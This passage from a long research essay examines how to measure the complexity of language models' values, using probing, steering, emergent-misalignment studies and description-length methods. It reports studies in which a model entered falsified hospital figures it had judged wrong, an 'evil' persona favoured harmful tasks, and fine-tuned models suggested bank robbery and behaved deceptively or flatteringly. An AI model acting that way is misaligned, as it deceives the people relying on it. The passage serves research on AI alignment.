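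Direct tests suggest that a model can encode much more information about moral categories than it uses in its verdicts. When Liga and colleagues asked models to categorize a phrase, the models gave the highest probability to the right one of five categories 81% to 92% of the time. But removing or swapping the direction for the moral category weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports a similar result for ethical theories such as utilitarianism. Probes could partly predict which theory a step of reasoning would use, but the team estimated that steering could reduce switching between theories by at most 7% to 9%.

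Even a model's explicit moral judgments may not determine what it does. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked models to judge what somebody should do and, separately, to choose as that person. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can protect her job by falsifying the average waiting time. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that she should report the true figure, but when placed in her position it entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, it usually chose an action it had judged wrong. This happened less often when the pressure was absent.

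Some of this gap between judgments and actions may arise because the model could reason before judging but had to choose an action by answering with a single letter. When it reasoned about the stakes first, its actions came closer to its judgments. But this does not explain why two assistants built on the same Llama-3.1 base model differed. Meta's version showed the gap, while the test detected none in Tulu 3, which was trained by the research institute Ai2. Probing the moral concepts in the shared base model could not have predicted which assistant would act on its judgments.

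To measure the weights, researchers would have to connect the probes to the model's choices. They could write pairs of cases that differ only in whether an act betrays a friend, and record how much the betrayal changes what it chooses. They could then remove the loyalty direction and check whether that effect shrinks while the effects of harm and unfairness stay the same. They would need to repeat the test in many settings, because the weight on loyalty might be large between friends and negligible between business rivals.

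## Probing whether personas share one preference vector

Probing for concerns such as harm or loyalty requires researchers to list those concerns first. They can instead look for one direction in a model's activations that predicts its choices, whatever the reasons for those choices. Such a direction could be the shared scale that a fitted utility function assumes, but a network with one scale would not necessarily have simple values.

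In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this direction in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They also tested whether it still works when the model plays a different character, or persona. The Assistant is their name for the default persona, which a model adopts when it isn't given another.

### From task choices to a vector

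Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 prompts, including real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed a model two prompts at a time, let it choose which task to complete, and fitted a utility to each task with the method that Mazeika and colleagues had used for outcomes.

They then gave the model each task by itself and recorded its activations at the marker that ends the user's message. They trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from these activations, and the probe's weights form the preference vector. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left one of 14 topics out of training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872, so the probe had learned more than which topics each model likes.

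The probe also followed changes in preference when the task stayed the same. Telling the model "you adore cheese" raised its scores for tasks about cheese. For tasks on the topics mentioned, the changes in score correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character an interest or an aversion. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50.

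To steer Gemma's choices, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations over one task's text and subtracted it over the other's. At the strongest setting, 6% of the typical size of the activations, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time with the signs reversed. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The researchers set the 6% limit after seeing the results, but that alone could hardly explain such a large swing.

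### The same vector under opposed preferences

Gilg and colleagues then wrote six personas for Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys other people's suffering. They measured each persona's utilities separately. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that always recovered the Assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil persona's choices slightly worse than chance. But the Assistant's probe produced predictions that correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities.

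Another test compared responses that carried out harmful requests with responses to harmless requests on the same topics. On average, the probe scored the harmless ones 4.52 points higher under the Assistant but the harmful ones 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate network's representation of the same text showed no such reversal. The reversal appeared only in Gemma's activations at the end of the response. At the end of the request, and in Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

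The Assistant's vector also steered the other personas. Averaged over all six, it moved the chance of choosing the boosted task from about 5% to 95%. On open questions, it raised a judge's rating of how evil the evil persona was from 3.14 to 4.9, but left the Assistant's rating at the bottom of the scale.

These results are evidence that a network's values can be complex even if it represents preferences along a single direction. If a helpful assistant and a sadist can share that direction, we can't tell what either of them wants from the direction alone. They differ in whatever determines where each task falls along it.

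The sharing is also only partial. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. Across 30 pairings of the six personas, when a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the second persona's preferences, but at 0.67 with the first's. Each vector therefore reflects some preferences specific to the persona it was trained on, along with any scale the personas share.

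The vectors for the seven personas, including the Assistant, had an average cosine of only 0.09. This is weaker evidence against a shared preference vector than it seems, because two probes can make identical predictions and still have a cosine of zero. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together, one probe can use only the first and the other only the second.

### Where the causal evidence is weaker

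Steering worked only in Gemma. The probe predicted utilities better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering Qwen at a comparable strength changed the chance of choosing a task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen may need a different steering method because it sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. Still, Qwen is another case where a direction predicts choices well but has not been shown to control them.

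When Gilg and colleagues erased the component of Gemma's activations along the vector, the model still made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. They suggest that either the information is spread over enough other directions for the model to manage without this one, or one direction among 5,376 dimensions is too small to matter. The second explanation fits poorly with their control, because removing a random direction left only 75% to 97% of choices unchanged. The model does not seem to need the vector to choose, even though pushing hard along it changes choices.

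The vector is also not unique. A new probe trained after the vector was removed predicted utilities on familiar topics nearly as well. It failed to generalize to new topics, which supports treating the first vector as special. But the new probe's direction predicted preferences under other personas almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. So at least two dimensions are involved when a persona changes the model's preferences.

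Personas created by training gave mixed results. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be sadistic, then tested the original and sadistic models' probes on each other. The correlations were close to zero, at −0.10 and +0.05. Results were better for a smaller Llama model, whose probe beat the simple comparison of utilities for all eleven characters tested, though the researchers picked the best layer for each character. Some kinds of training may build a new scale, whereas a prompt may leave the network's usual one in place.

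A commenter on an early version of the paper suggested that the vector might mark text that is likely to appear in the answer rather than text the model favours. A team member replied that the probe is run on a single task, with no choice presented. This answers the objection to the probe's predictions, but boosting a task's text during steering could still make the task more prominent rather than more attractive. The team concedes in the paper that its tests do not rule out every explanation of this kind.

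### One axis for good and true

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the broader claim that models place judgments of what is good and what is true on the same axis, much as some neuroscientists think the brain converts different rewards into a common currency.

They showed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They chose 134 of these to roughly balance the two answers, then computed the principal components of the activations just before each answer. At layer 28 of 48, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

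Steering along this component also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. It influenced choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged simple factual statements such as "a comes before b", positions along this component correlated at 0.995 with positions along a separate axis derived from those judgments.

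Strong steering could also corrupt the model's reasoning. To justify the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues found similar axes and steering effects in eight models.

This is good evidence for a common representation of verdicts, but the study's design made it likely that such an axis would appear. The researchers balanced the answers, recorded activations at the moment of decision, and looked for the largest source of variation. A network about to answer "support" or "oppose" must represent that difference, however many considerations led to the answer. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones, which is what we would expect if it represents agreement.

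The breadth of the axis also limits what it can reveal about values. A model's support for legal abortion does not rest on the same reasons as a judgment based on alphabetical order, so an axis that the two judgments share can represent their verdicts but not the reasons for them.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested more directly whether one scale can handle conflicts between values. They wrote requests that put two values in tension, such as instructions for knocking down a wasp nest, which is helpful but dangerous. They then gave each of ten values a fixed number λ, called a loading, and modelled the outcome of a conflict between values i and j as

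margin = (λ_i − λ_j) · z,

where z is the network's position along one shared direction and a positive margin favours value i. They fitted the direction and the loadings to some conflicts and used them to predict others. The predictions scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on average across five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Adding a second dimension helped little, but this is only limited evidence for a single scale because Che and Wu tested it on just five conflicts. At least four of those involved helpfulness or autonomy, where one direction already worked well. The single direction did worse on conflicts between two protective values. In two models, the direction that decided between fairness and privacy was almost unrelated to the shared one. The shared direction may mostly separate doing what the user wants from protecting somebody, and a network that weighs one kind of protection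 against another would need more than this one direction.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Proponents of the low-dimensional view of values cite emergent misalignment as further evidence. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, and it then suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features and found ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Steering along one of these, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering in the opposite direction suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models.

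Later work found similar effects in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models and found that steering a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a small group of directions that existed in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Blocking these directions throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. It also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the directions play a part in learning that behaviour as well as in spreading misconduct to other subjects.

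Types of misconduct that arise by a common route can still differ from one another. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The usual single score left 40.5% of the variation in these behaviours unexplained. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase.

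Some of this variation may reflect differences between the original models. Most of the largest disagreements came from deception, and the automated judges agreed only modestly with a human about which answers were deceptive. Even so, the results give little reason to think that a single misconduct score fully describes what changed.

### Fifty considerations and one score

Even if one direction predicted all of a network's verdicts and steering along it worked perfectly, the network's values might not be simple. Suppose a network rates an action on fifty considerations, such as deception, injury, consent and broken promises. It adds up the weighted ratings, writes the total along one direction and approves the action if the total is positive.

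A nurse lies to a patient about a diagnosis to spare her distress. Deception contributes −4, relief from distress +3 and disrespect for the patient's choices −2, for a total of −3. A driver blocks a fire exit. Danger contributes −2 and rule-breaking −1, also for a total of −3. The two actions have the same position along the direction, although they share no considerations. Adding 4 to each score makes the network approve both actions.

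A second network might weight each consideration differently in each of twenty settings, such as hospitals, friendships and business deals. A third network's scores might depend only on harm. All three networks can represent their scores along a single direction.

| | Harm only | Fifty considerations, fixed weights | Fifty considerations, weights for 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction predicts every verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
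| Steering can reverse every verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Considerations that can move the score | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| A consideration has the same weight in every setting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bits for the weights, at 8 bits each | 8 | 400 | 8,000 |

The first two rows correspond to the usual probing and steering tests, which do not distinguish the networks. The third and fourth rows require changing one consideration at a time. If the nurse tells the truth and everything else stays the same, her score rises from −3 to +1. Removing deception from the driver's case has no effect on the score, because the case involves none.

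A real probe would also be less accurate than this one. If the fifty considerations vary independently and contribute equally to the variance of the score, a probe that captures only 38 of them will correlate with the score at √(38/50), or 0.87. This is as high as the correlation in Gemma, so even a good probe could miss a dozen considerations.

*The Value Axis* (2026) is close to a real version of this example. It constructs one direction from 50 criteria for judging a model's output, 15 about form and 35 about meaning. Steering along the direction affects the model's stated confidence and how often it backtracks on math problems. But deriving a direction from 50 criteria does not show that the network itself adds those criteria together. Showing that would require evidence about what determines the network's activation along the direction.

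Reblitz-Richardson found directions for the moral foundations that overlap only partly, which is some evidence that a network can represent moral concerns separately before it produces a verdict. Several distinct directions could still contribute to one score. Liga and colleagues found that the same attention heads affected moral and non-moral verdicts, but this could also happen if different concerns were combined into a final score.

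### The elephant objection

A critic of the low-dimensional argument makes the same point using elephants as an example. A network may well have a single direction for "elephant", but sending the value along that direction to an alien who had never encountered an elephant would not explain what one is. The value is useful only to a network that can already recognize elephants. Similarly, a goodness direction measures how good something is by standards the network already has, but doesn't describe those standards.

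*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) expresses this distinction mathematically. It writes the activations for an input x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … .

Each a is a direction, and each z is a function that sets that direction's strength for a given input. The paper notes that z can be viewed as the feature's "definition". For an elephant feature, a is a list of numbers, while z has to respond to trunks, tusks, photographs, cartoons and the word "elephant" in many languages. A probe can find a without revealing how the network computes z.

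Gemma's preference vector is itself a long description. It contains 5,376 numbers, which take about 43,000 bits at eight bits each, more than twenty times the 1,832 bits needed to list ratings for all 229 acts in the Moral Composition Arena. Much of that precision may be unnecessary, but even a less precise vector would be useless without Gemma.

Defenders of the low-dimensional view reply that the definition cannot be arbitrarily long, because the weights that compute it have a finite size. A network with 8 billion parameters takes 64 billion bits to store at eight bits per parameter, and those bits also encode unrelated knowledge, such as chemistry and French grammar. The network's concept of goodness must fit within the share of the weights that computes it. If researchers could measure that share, they would have an upper limit on the length of the definition.

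This is a fair answer to the claim that the concept could be unlimited, but 64 billion bits is a very loose limit. If only one weight in a thousand mattered, the limit would still be 64 million bits. The share of weights that matter is also hard to define, because the weights used to recognize an injury help the network answer medical questions as well as moral ones. Counting every weight that affects the goodness score would include much of the network's general knowledge, while counting only weights with no other use might leave almost none.

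The elephant objection does not show that values are complex, either. A network with an enormous definition of harm could still have simple values, because it might base every verdict on harm alone.

### Tracing what feeds the direction

Researchers need to work backwards from the score to distinguish a shared scale from shared content. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) offer a possible first step in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they found a direction that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then inserted the trained copy's attention head outputs into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how far each shifted the activations towards that direction.

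Haseeb and Tahir tested 368 heads, and three ranked among the top five in all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. These rates come from only nine prompts. The three shared heads' outputs from one copy could also partly replace those in another. But all the top heads were within six layers of the point where Haseeb and Tahir measured the direction, so these heads might collect separate signals from earlier layers instead of containing the shared content.

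An experiment on values could start with the matched pairs proposed for measuring the weight on loyalty and add pairs about lies, injuries and broken promises. Researchers would present each pair in several settings and under several personas. They would then copy the output of each part of the network from one case in a pair to the other, record how much the score changed, and repeat the process on the parts that feed the most influential heads.

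If lying, injury and promise-breaking all affect the score because the network represents them as harm, their effects should pass through the same harm signal well before the score, and blocking that signal should remove all three effects. If they share only a scale, each should have its own route until near the end, and most of lying's effect should remain when the harm signal is blocked. Comparing settings would show whether a lie has the same influence in each. Comparing personas would show whether the evil character reverses the weights on the same considerations or responds to different ones.

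Gemma kept making almost all the same choices after Gilg and colleagues removed its preference vector, so tracing only what feeds that vector could miss how the network normally makes its choices. Researchers would first need to find a set of directions whose removal disrupts the choices, then trace what feeds the whole set.

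## Measuring values by the length of a program

Gemma's preference vector is useless without Gemma, so researchers who count the bits in a model's values have to decide what a reader of the description already has. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, build that decision into a measure called task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. They estimate it for programs that can call a trained language model, and they don't count the model toward the program's length.

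They wanted to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all of its knowledge during pre-training, when it learns to predict text, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to answer in. If that is right, a very short program should be enough to get good answers out of a base model. Their main tasks were school mathematics, translation and following instructions, but the measure could also be applied to value judgments because it needs only a set of questions and a way to score the answers.

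### Two formulas and three kinds of program

A task T consists of the possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at score δ is

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ },

the length in bits of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ. With access to a trained model whose weights are θ, it becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

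P_θ is the program running with access to the model's weights, and the length of the weights does not count toward the program's length. Both formulas have the same form as C(a), with programs as the descriptions and the score in place of fidelity.

A program that solved school mathematics problems without a trained model would have to contain a good deal of English and arithmetic. A program that can use a language model may need only a few lines telling the model what to do. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model holds about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure this difference, because estimating the first length would require finding a short program of the first kind.

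Like Kolmogorov complexity, both lengths are uncomputable, so they searched for short programs, each of which gives an upper limit. The programs are Python scripts, and software libraries are free. Each program stores one of three things:

- a prompt with worked examples, and sometimes instructions, which the program places before every question;
- some training data, on which the program trains the model before asking it anything;
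- a small set of changes to the model's weights.

The model compresses the prompts and the training data. A text to which it assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so more predictable text takes fewer bits. Only the finished program counts towards the length, however much data and computing went into finding it. Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training data at intermediate lengths, and weight changes at the longest.

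### What a few thousand bits can do

Before adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation.

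The part of each program that concerns the task is shorter still. In programs that store prompts or training data, the script alone takes between 2,832 and 3,704 bits, so at most about 1,500 of the 4,358 bits can be about mathematics. Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits, a gain of six percentage points for a program 275 times as long. On instruction following, the models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores.

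Training after pre-training sharply reduced the program length needed. The base version of Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics and 25 million in following instructions. After further training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either score. The developers included training data for both benchmarks in that further training, which may explain part of the drop.

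This result matters when choosing a reference model for a study of values. A finished assistant might reproduce another assistant's verdicts with almost no program, because its developers already trained similar values into it. If the reference is a base model, the program has to supply whatever the later training added.

### Turning verdicts into a task

To apply the method to values, a researcher would use the verdicts of the model under study, the target, as the correct answers. The target would judge perhaps 20,000 cases, several times each, and its usual verdict on each case would count as correct. A program's score would be its fidelity on held-out cases. The researcher would then look for the shortest programs that let a base model reproduce 80%, 90% and 95% of the target's verdicts. The lengths of these programs would give the curve C(a), with Python and the base model as the description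 language.

All three kinds of program can also be used for values. A prompt could contain rules extracted from the verdicts, as in Inverse Constitutional AI, or a few example verdicts. A weight change could come from training the base model to match the target. Some evidence suggests that small weight changes would be enough. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations between a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of it trained on human preferences, and concluded that the training had acted through a few directions in the middle layers, but did not measure this in bits.

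If a program stored training data, the text of the cases would take up far more of its length than the verdicts. A 100-word dilemma might take several hundred bits even after compression, while its yes-or-no verdict takes at most one. The program could instead have the base model write practice cases from a fixed random seed, and store only the target's verdicts on them.

The researcher would also have to separate the bits that describe the target's values from those needed to get a base model to answer questions at all. One control is to measure how many bits the base model needs to reliably answer factual questions about the same cases, such as whether anybody in the story lies. If the factual task takes 3,500 bits and the moral one takes 4,000, most of the program has nothing to do with values. The measurement is feasible for closed chatbots because it requires only their answers, but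 each search requires running or training an open base model many times.

Nobody appears to have published such a measurement. The nearest work concerns people's values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings, on matters such as political opinions or hate speech, and write a short description of the person's values. A second model, trained for this task, then predicted the person's other ratings from the description. They measured the information in a description by how much it reduced the average −log p of the correct rating, compared with predictions made without any information about the person. On four large datasets, the best descriptions preserved more than 70% of the information in the ratings they summarized.

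Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that shared a profile. On two of the datasets, one about political opinions and one about toxic language, eight shared profiles predicted ratings roughly as well as a separate profile for each person. Picking one of eight groups takes only three bits. On a dataset of moral judgments covering some 4,000 values, grouping preserved much less of the individual profiles' predictive accuracy.

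Three bits is not the complexity of anyone's values, however. The predicting model had already learned what the raters have in common, so shared values add nothing to the three bits, just as they disappear from a principal component analysis. The profiles are also much longer than three bits. Sorensen and colleagues measured how well descriptions predict ratings, not how short a description could be.

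### Paying for rules and mistakes

A researcher who plots C(a) has to choose which accuracy to care about. A two-part code makes that choice automatically by adding the cost of the rules to the cost of correcting their mistakes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, write the total as

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here θ is the set of rules, or whatever else makes the predictions, and L(θ) is its length. The sum runs over all the cases x and their answers y, and each answer takes more bits to encode the less probable it is under the rules.

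Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 yes-or-no judgments, half of them yes. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. A researcher finds five rules with a fidelity of 80%, each of which takes 60 bits, roughly the compressed length of ten English words. The rules cost 300 bits. Correcting them costs

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits

per judgment, or 722 bits altogether. The total is 1,022 bits, so the rules are a slightly worse description than the plain list. With 10,000 judgments, the rules still cost 300 bits and the corrections cost 7,219. The total of 7,519 is well below the 10,000 bits of a list.

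The rules take 300 bits to state and save 0.278 bits per judgment, so they start to shorten the total description at about 1,080 judgments. A longer list of rules needs a larger sample. The last column of the table adds fifty rules of the same length, with a fidelity of 90%.

| Judgments | Plain list | Five rules, 80% fidelity | Fifty rules, 90% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 1,022 bits | 3,469 bits |
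| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 7,519 bits | 7,690 bits |
| 100,000 | 100,000 bits | 72,493 bits | 49,900 bits |

The best description of the same chatbot is the plain list at 1,000 judgments, five rules at 10,000 and fifty rules at 100,000. Rules can fail to compress 1,000 judgments even if the values aren't complex, because in a sample this small, even five mediocre rules take more space to state than they save. The success of five rules at 10,000 doesn't show that the values are simple, either. A researcher should compare models on the same number of judgments, and keep adding judgments until the best list of rules stops growing.

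The result also depends on the baseline. If the chatbot answered "no" to 80% of the questions, predicting "no" every time would also require 0.722 bits of corrections per judgment, but no bits for rules. Under this way of coding mistakes, the description using the five rules would then be longer at every sample size.

Random inconsistency lengthens only the corrections. If the chatbot gives its usual answer 90% of the time, the corrections take about 0.469 bits per judgment even when the rules are perfect. An erratic chatbot would therefore have a longer total than a consistent one with the same values. To compare their values, researchers should compare the length of the best rules without the corrections.

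### Charging probes for their length

Voita and Titov developed their version of the code for probes, which can be accurate for uninformative reasons. They trained small neural networks as probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on labels that gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because a large enough probe can memorize a random label for every word. But the random labels took 267,000 bits to encode, including the bits needed to describe the probe, and the real ones took only 163,000. One layer up, the random labels took 470,000 bits, with 91.9% accuracy, and the real ones took 85,000 bits, with 97.5% accuracy.

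Researchers can measure a probe's length without writing out its weights. In an online code, they train the probe on a small portion of the labels, count the bits it needs to encode the next portion, retrain it on both, and continue. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples produces a short code. The two methods agreed in Voita and Titov's experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes earlier work in which online codes gave much tighter limits than codes that encode the weights directly.

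The same procedure would work with a chatbot's verdicts as the labels, but the result would depend on where the activations came from. Just before a chatbot answers, its activations already contain the verdict, so the code would be short even if the chatbot's values were complex. Activations from a base model would be more informative, because the probe would have to learn whatever the chatbot does differently from the base model.

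### Compressing the whole network

Some researchers estimate the complexity of everything a network has learned by compressing its weights. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues did this with small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. They rounded and simplified each network's weights as much as they could without changing its performance on the training data by more than a set amount. They compressed the simplified weights with gzip, an ordinary compression program, and used the file size as an upper limit on the network's complexity. The file size rose while a network memorized the training examples and fell when it found the general pattern. It stayed high in networks that never found the pattern.

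Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, estimated complexity for larger networks. They rounded the weights, split them into small blocks of zeros and ones, and looked up each block's estimated complexity in a table based on how often tiny simulated computers produce that block. They compared the weights of 100 trained image models, which had up to 100 million parameters, with random weights and found that training had made the models' weights less complex. They report that complexity falls as networks learn and rises when they overfit.

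The two studies seem to disagree about the start of training, when DeMoss and colleagues saw complexity rise. This is probably because DeMoss and colleagues discarded any detail in the weights that didn't affect performance, which is nearly all the detail in an untrained network. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues kept much of that random detail, so their networks started out looking complex.

Neither study isolated anything like a value, so the fall in complexity doesn't support Ngo's prediction that values become simpler with training. In a language model, general knowledge would take up far more of the total complexity than values would. If the values took 10,000 bits and the weights 64 billion, the values would make up less than one part in six million of the total. Two assistants with opposite values could easily have almost identical complexity estimates.

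DeMoss and colleagues' procedure could come closer to measuring values with a different stopping rule. A researcher could simplify the weights until the model's moral judgments began to change, ignoring any damage to unrelated knowledge such as chemistry. But the remaining file would still include everything the model needs to understand the cases.

Another option is to compress only the difference between an assistant's weights and those of its base model. This removes most of the general knowledge, but the difference still includes what developers teach assistants about formatting answers, solving problems and writing code. The resulting limits are also loose. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that even at one bit per parameter, the difference for their smallest model would take 3 billion bits. That is a hundred times the size of their largest training dataset, so a program that stored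 the data instead would be far shorter.

### How far an upper limit can fall

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show how much an upper limit can shrink when researchers find a better method. The smallest weight change of the usual kind for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million numbers, which take 48 million bits at the usual precision. Morris and colleagues shared a handful of numbers across the whole network and let fixed random matrices spread their effect. By changing only 13 numbers, or 208 bits, they raised Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on the same kind of school mathematics. (The 208 bits leave out the code that applies the numbers.)

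It is unclear how much the model learned from them. Elsewhere, the paper cites earlier work in which the untrained model scored 88.2% on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may come from answering in the expected way. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. They tested only mathematics, and value judgments might not compress as much.

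Their result also depended on reinforcement learning. When they trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers. They suspect that imitation wastes capacity on irrelevant details of wording, while a reward indicates only whether the answer was right. A one-word verdict has no such details, so imitation might work better for values, and a careful study would try both methods.

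Upper limits alone cannot show that one model's verdicts are more complex than another's. If the shortest programs found for two chatbots take 2,000 and 20,000 bits, the first chatbot's verdicts fit in 2,000 bits, but the second's might too. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to lower their limits with a method that combined training data and weight changes, but failed. They could not tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the new method was poor.

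Some theoretical lower limits exist, but they depend on strong assumptions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a minimum for how much information about the true reward function a designer's version must contain to be safe. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption rules out patterns that would make a short description possible, much as Yudkowsky's counting argument does. The theorem also concerns what designers would need to specify, so it sets no minimum on the complexity of the values a network has learned.

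### What the reference model contributes

As with Kolmogorov complexity, changing the language changes every program's length by at most a constant, but when the language includes a trained model, the constant can be as large as the model. To run without Olmo3 32B, a program written for it would have to include the model's weights, which take 512 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so the bound is useless for programs of a few thousand bits.

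The choice of reference model also matters a lot in practice. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones to get close to their best scores. A chatbot's values would probably also look simpler if the reference were a larger base model, or one trained on more text about ethics.

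In the extreme case, the base model's pre-training text includes material about the target itself. If that text included thousands of conversations with a famous chatbot, the program could be a few words instructing the model to answer as that chatbot would, however complex the chatbot's values were. Researchers can avoid this by using a base model whose training text is older than the target.

They can't avoid a more general version of the problem, which also affects written rules that an interpreter model applies. "Judge as a decent person would" is six words long, the same as "Approve whatever causes the least harm", but it relies on everything the base model has learned about decency. Task complexity could therefore be the same for a model that considers only harm and one that weighs many things in context.

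If a developer wants to know how much they must add to a base model to get certain values, the six words are the right answer. But they would not refute Yudkowsky's thesis, which was about the length of human values without a trained model to draw on. An essay titled *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* roughly estimates that an AI would need to know between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes, based mostly on imagining shelves of books on subjects such as medicine, parenting and zookeeping. A commenter replies that the figure would be much lower for an AI that already had a snapshot of the internet. Both could be right, since they assume different reference points.

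Unlimited computing time would also shrink the figure. A commenter on *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* observes that a few bits would then be enough to work out human values, because simple physical laws ultimately produced all the data people learn from. But such a program would have to simulate the history of the world before it could judge a lie. A useful measure has to exclude such programs, so researchers should state how long a program may run as well as which model it may use.

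Researchers could distinguish a short rule from a short pointer to a rich concept by repeating the measurement with progressively weaker reference models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues already compared untrained, pre-trained and further-trained versions of the same model, and checkpoints from the middle of pre-training would add intermediate levels of ability. A program for the harm rule should stay short as long as the reference model can recognize harm, while a program for decency should grow as the reference models contain less information about promises and loyalty, because the program would have to supply what is missing. Weaker models also misread more cases, so each would need its own control with factual questions to separate missing values from missing competence.

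## Checking the measures on models with planted values

Nobody knows how complex any real chatbot's values are, so if one measure finds five considerations behind a chatbot's verdicts and another finds fifty, researchers can't tell which measure is wrong. Watching the chatbot for longer would not be enough, because even a complete record of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine what the agent is trying to achieve. To check the measures, researchers need models whose values they already know.

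### One choice, three agents

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for agents that may be irrational. They were thinking of AI systems that learn what people want by observing them, but the argument applies to any agent. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns those scores into actions. If π is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, then any pair that satisfies

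p(R) = π

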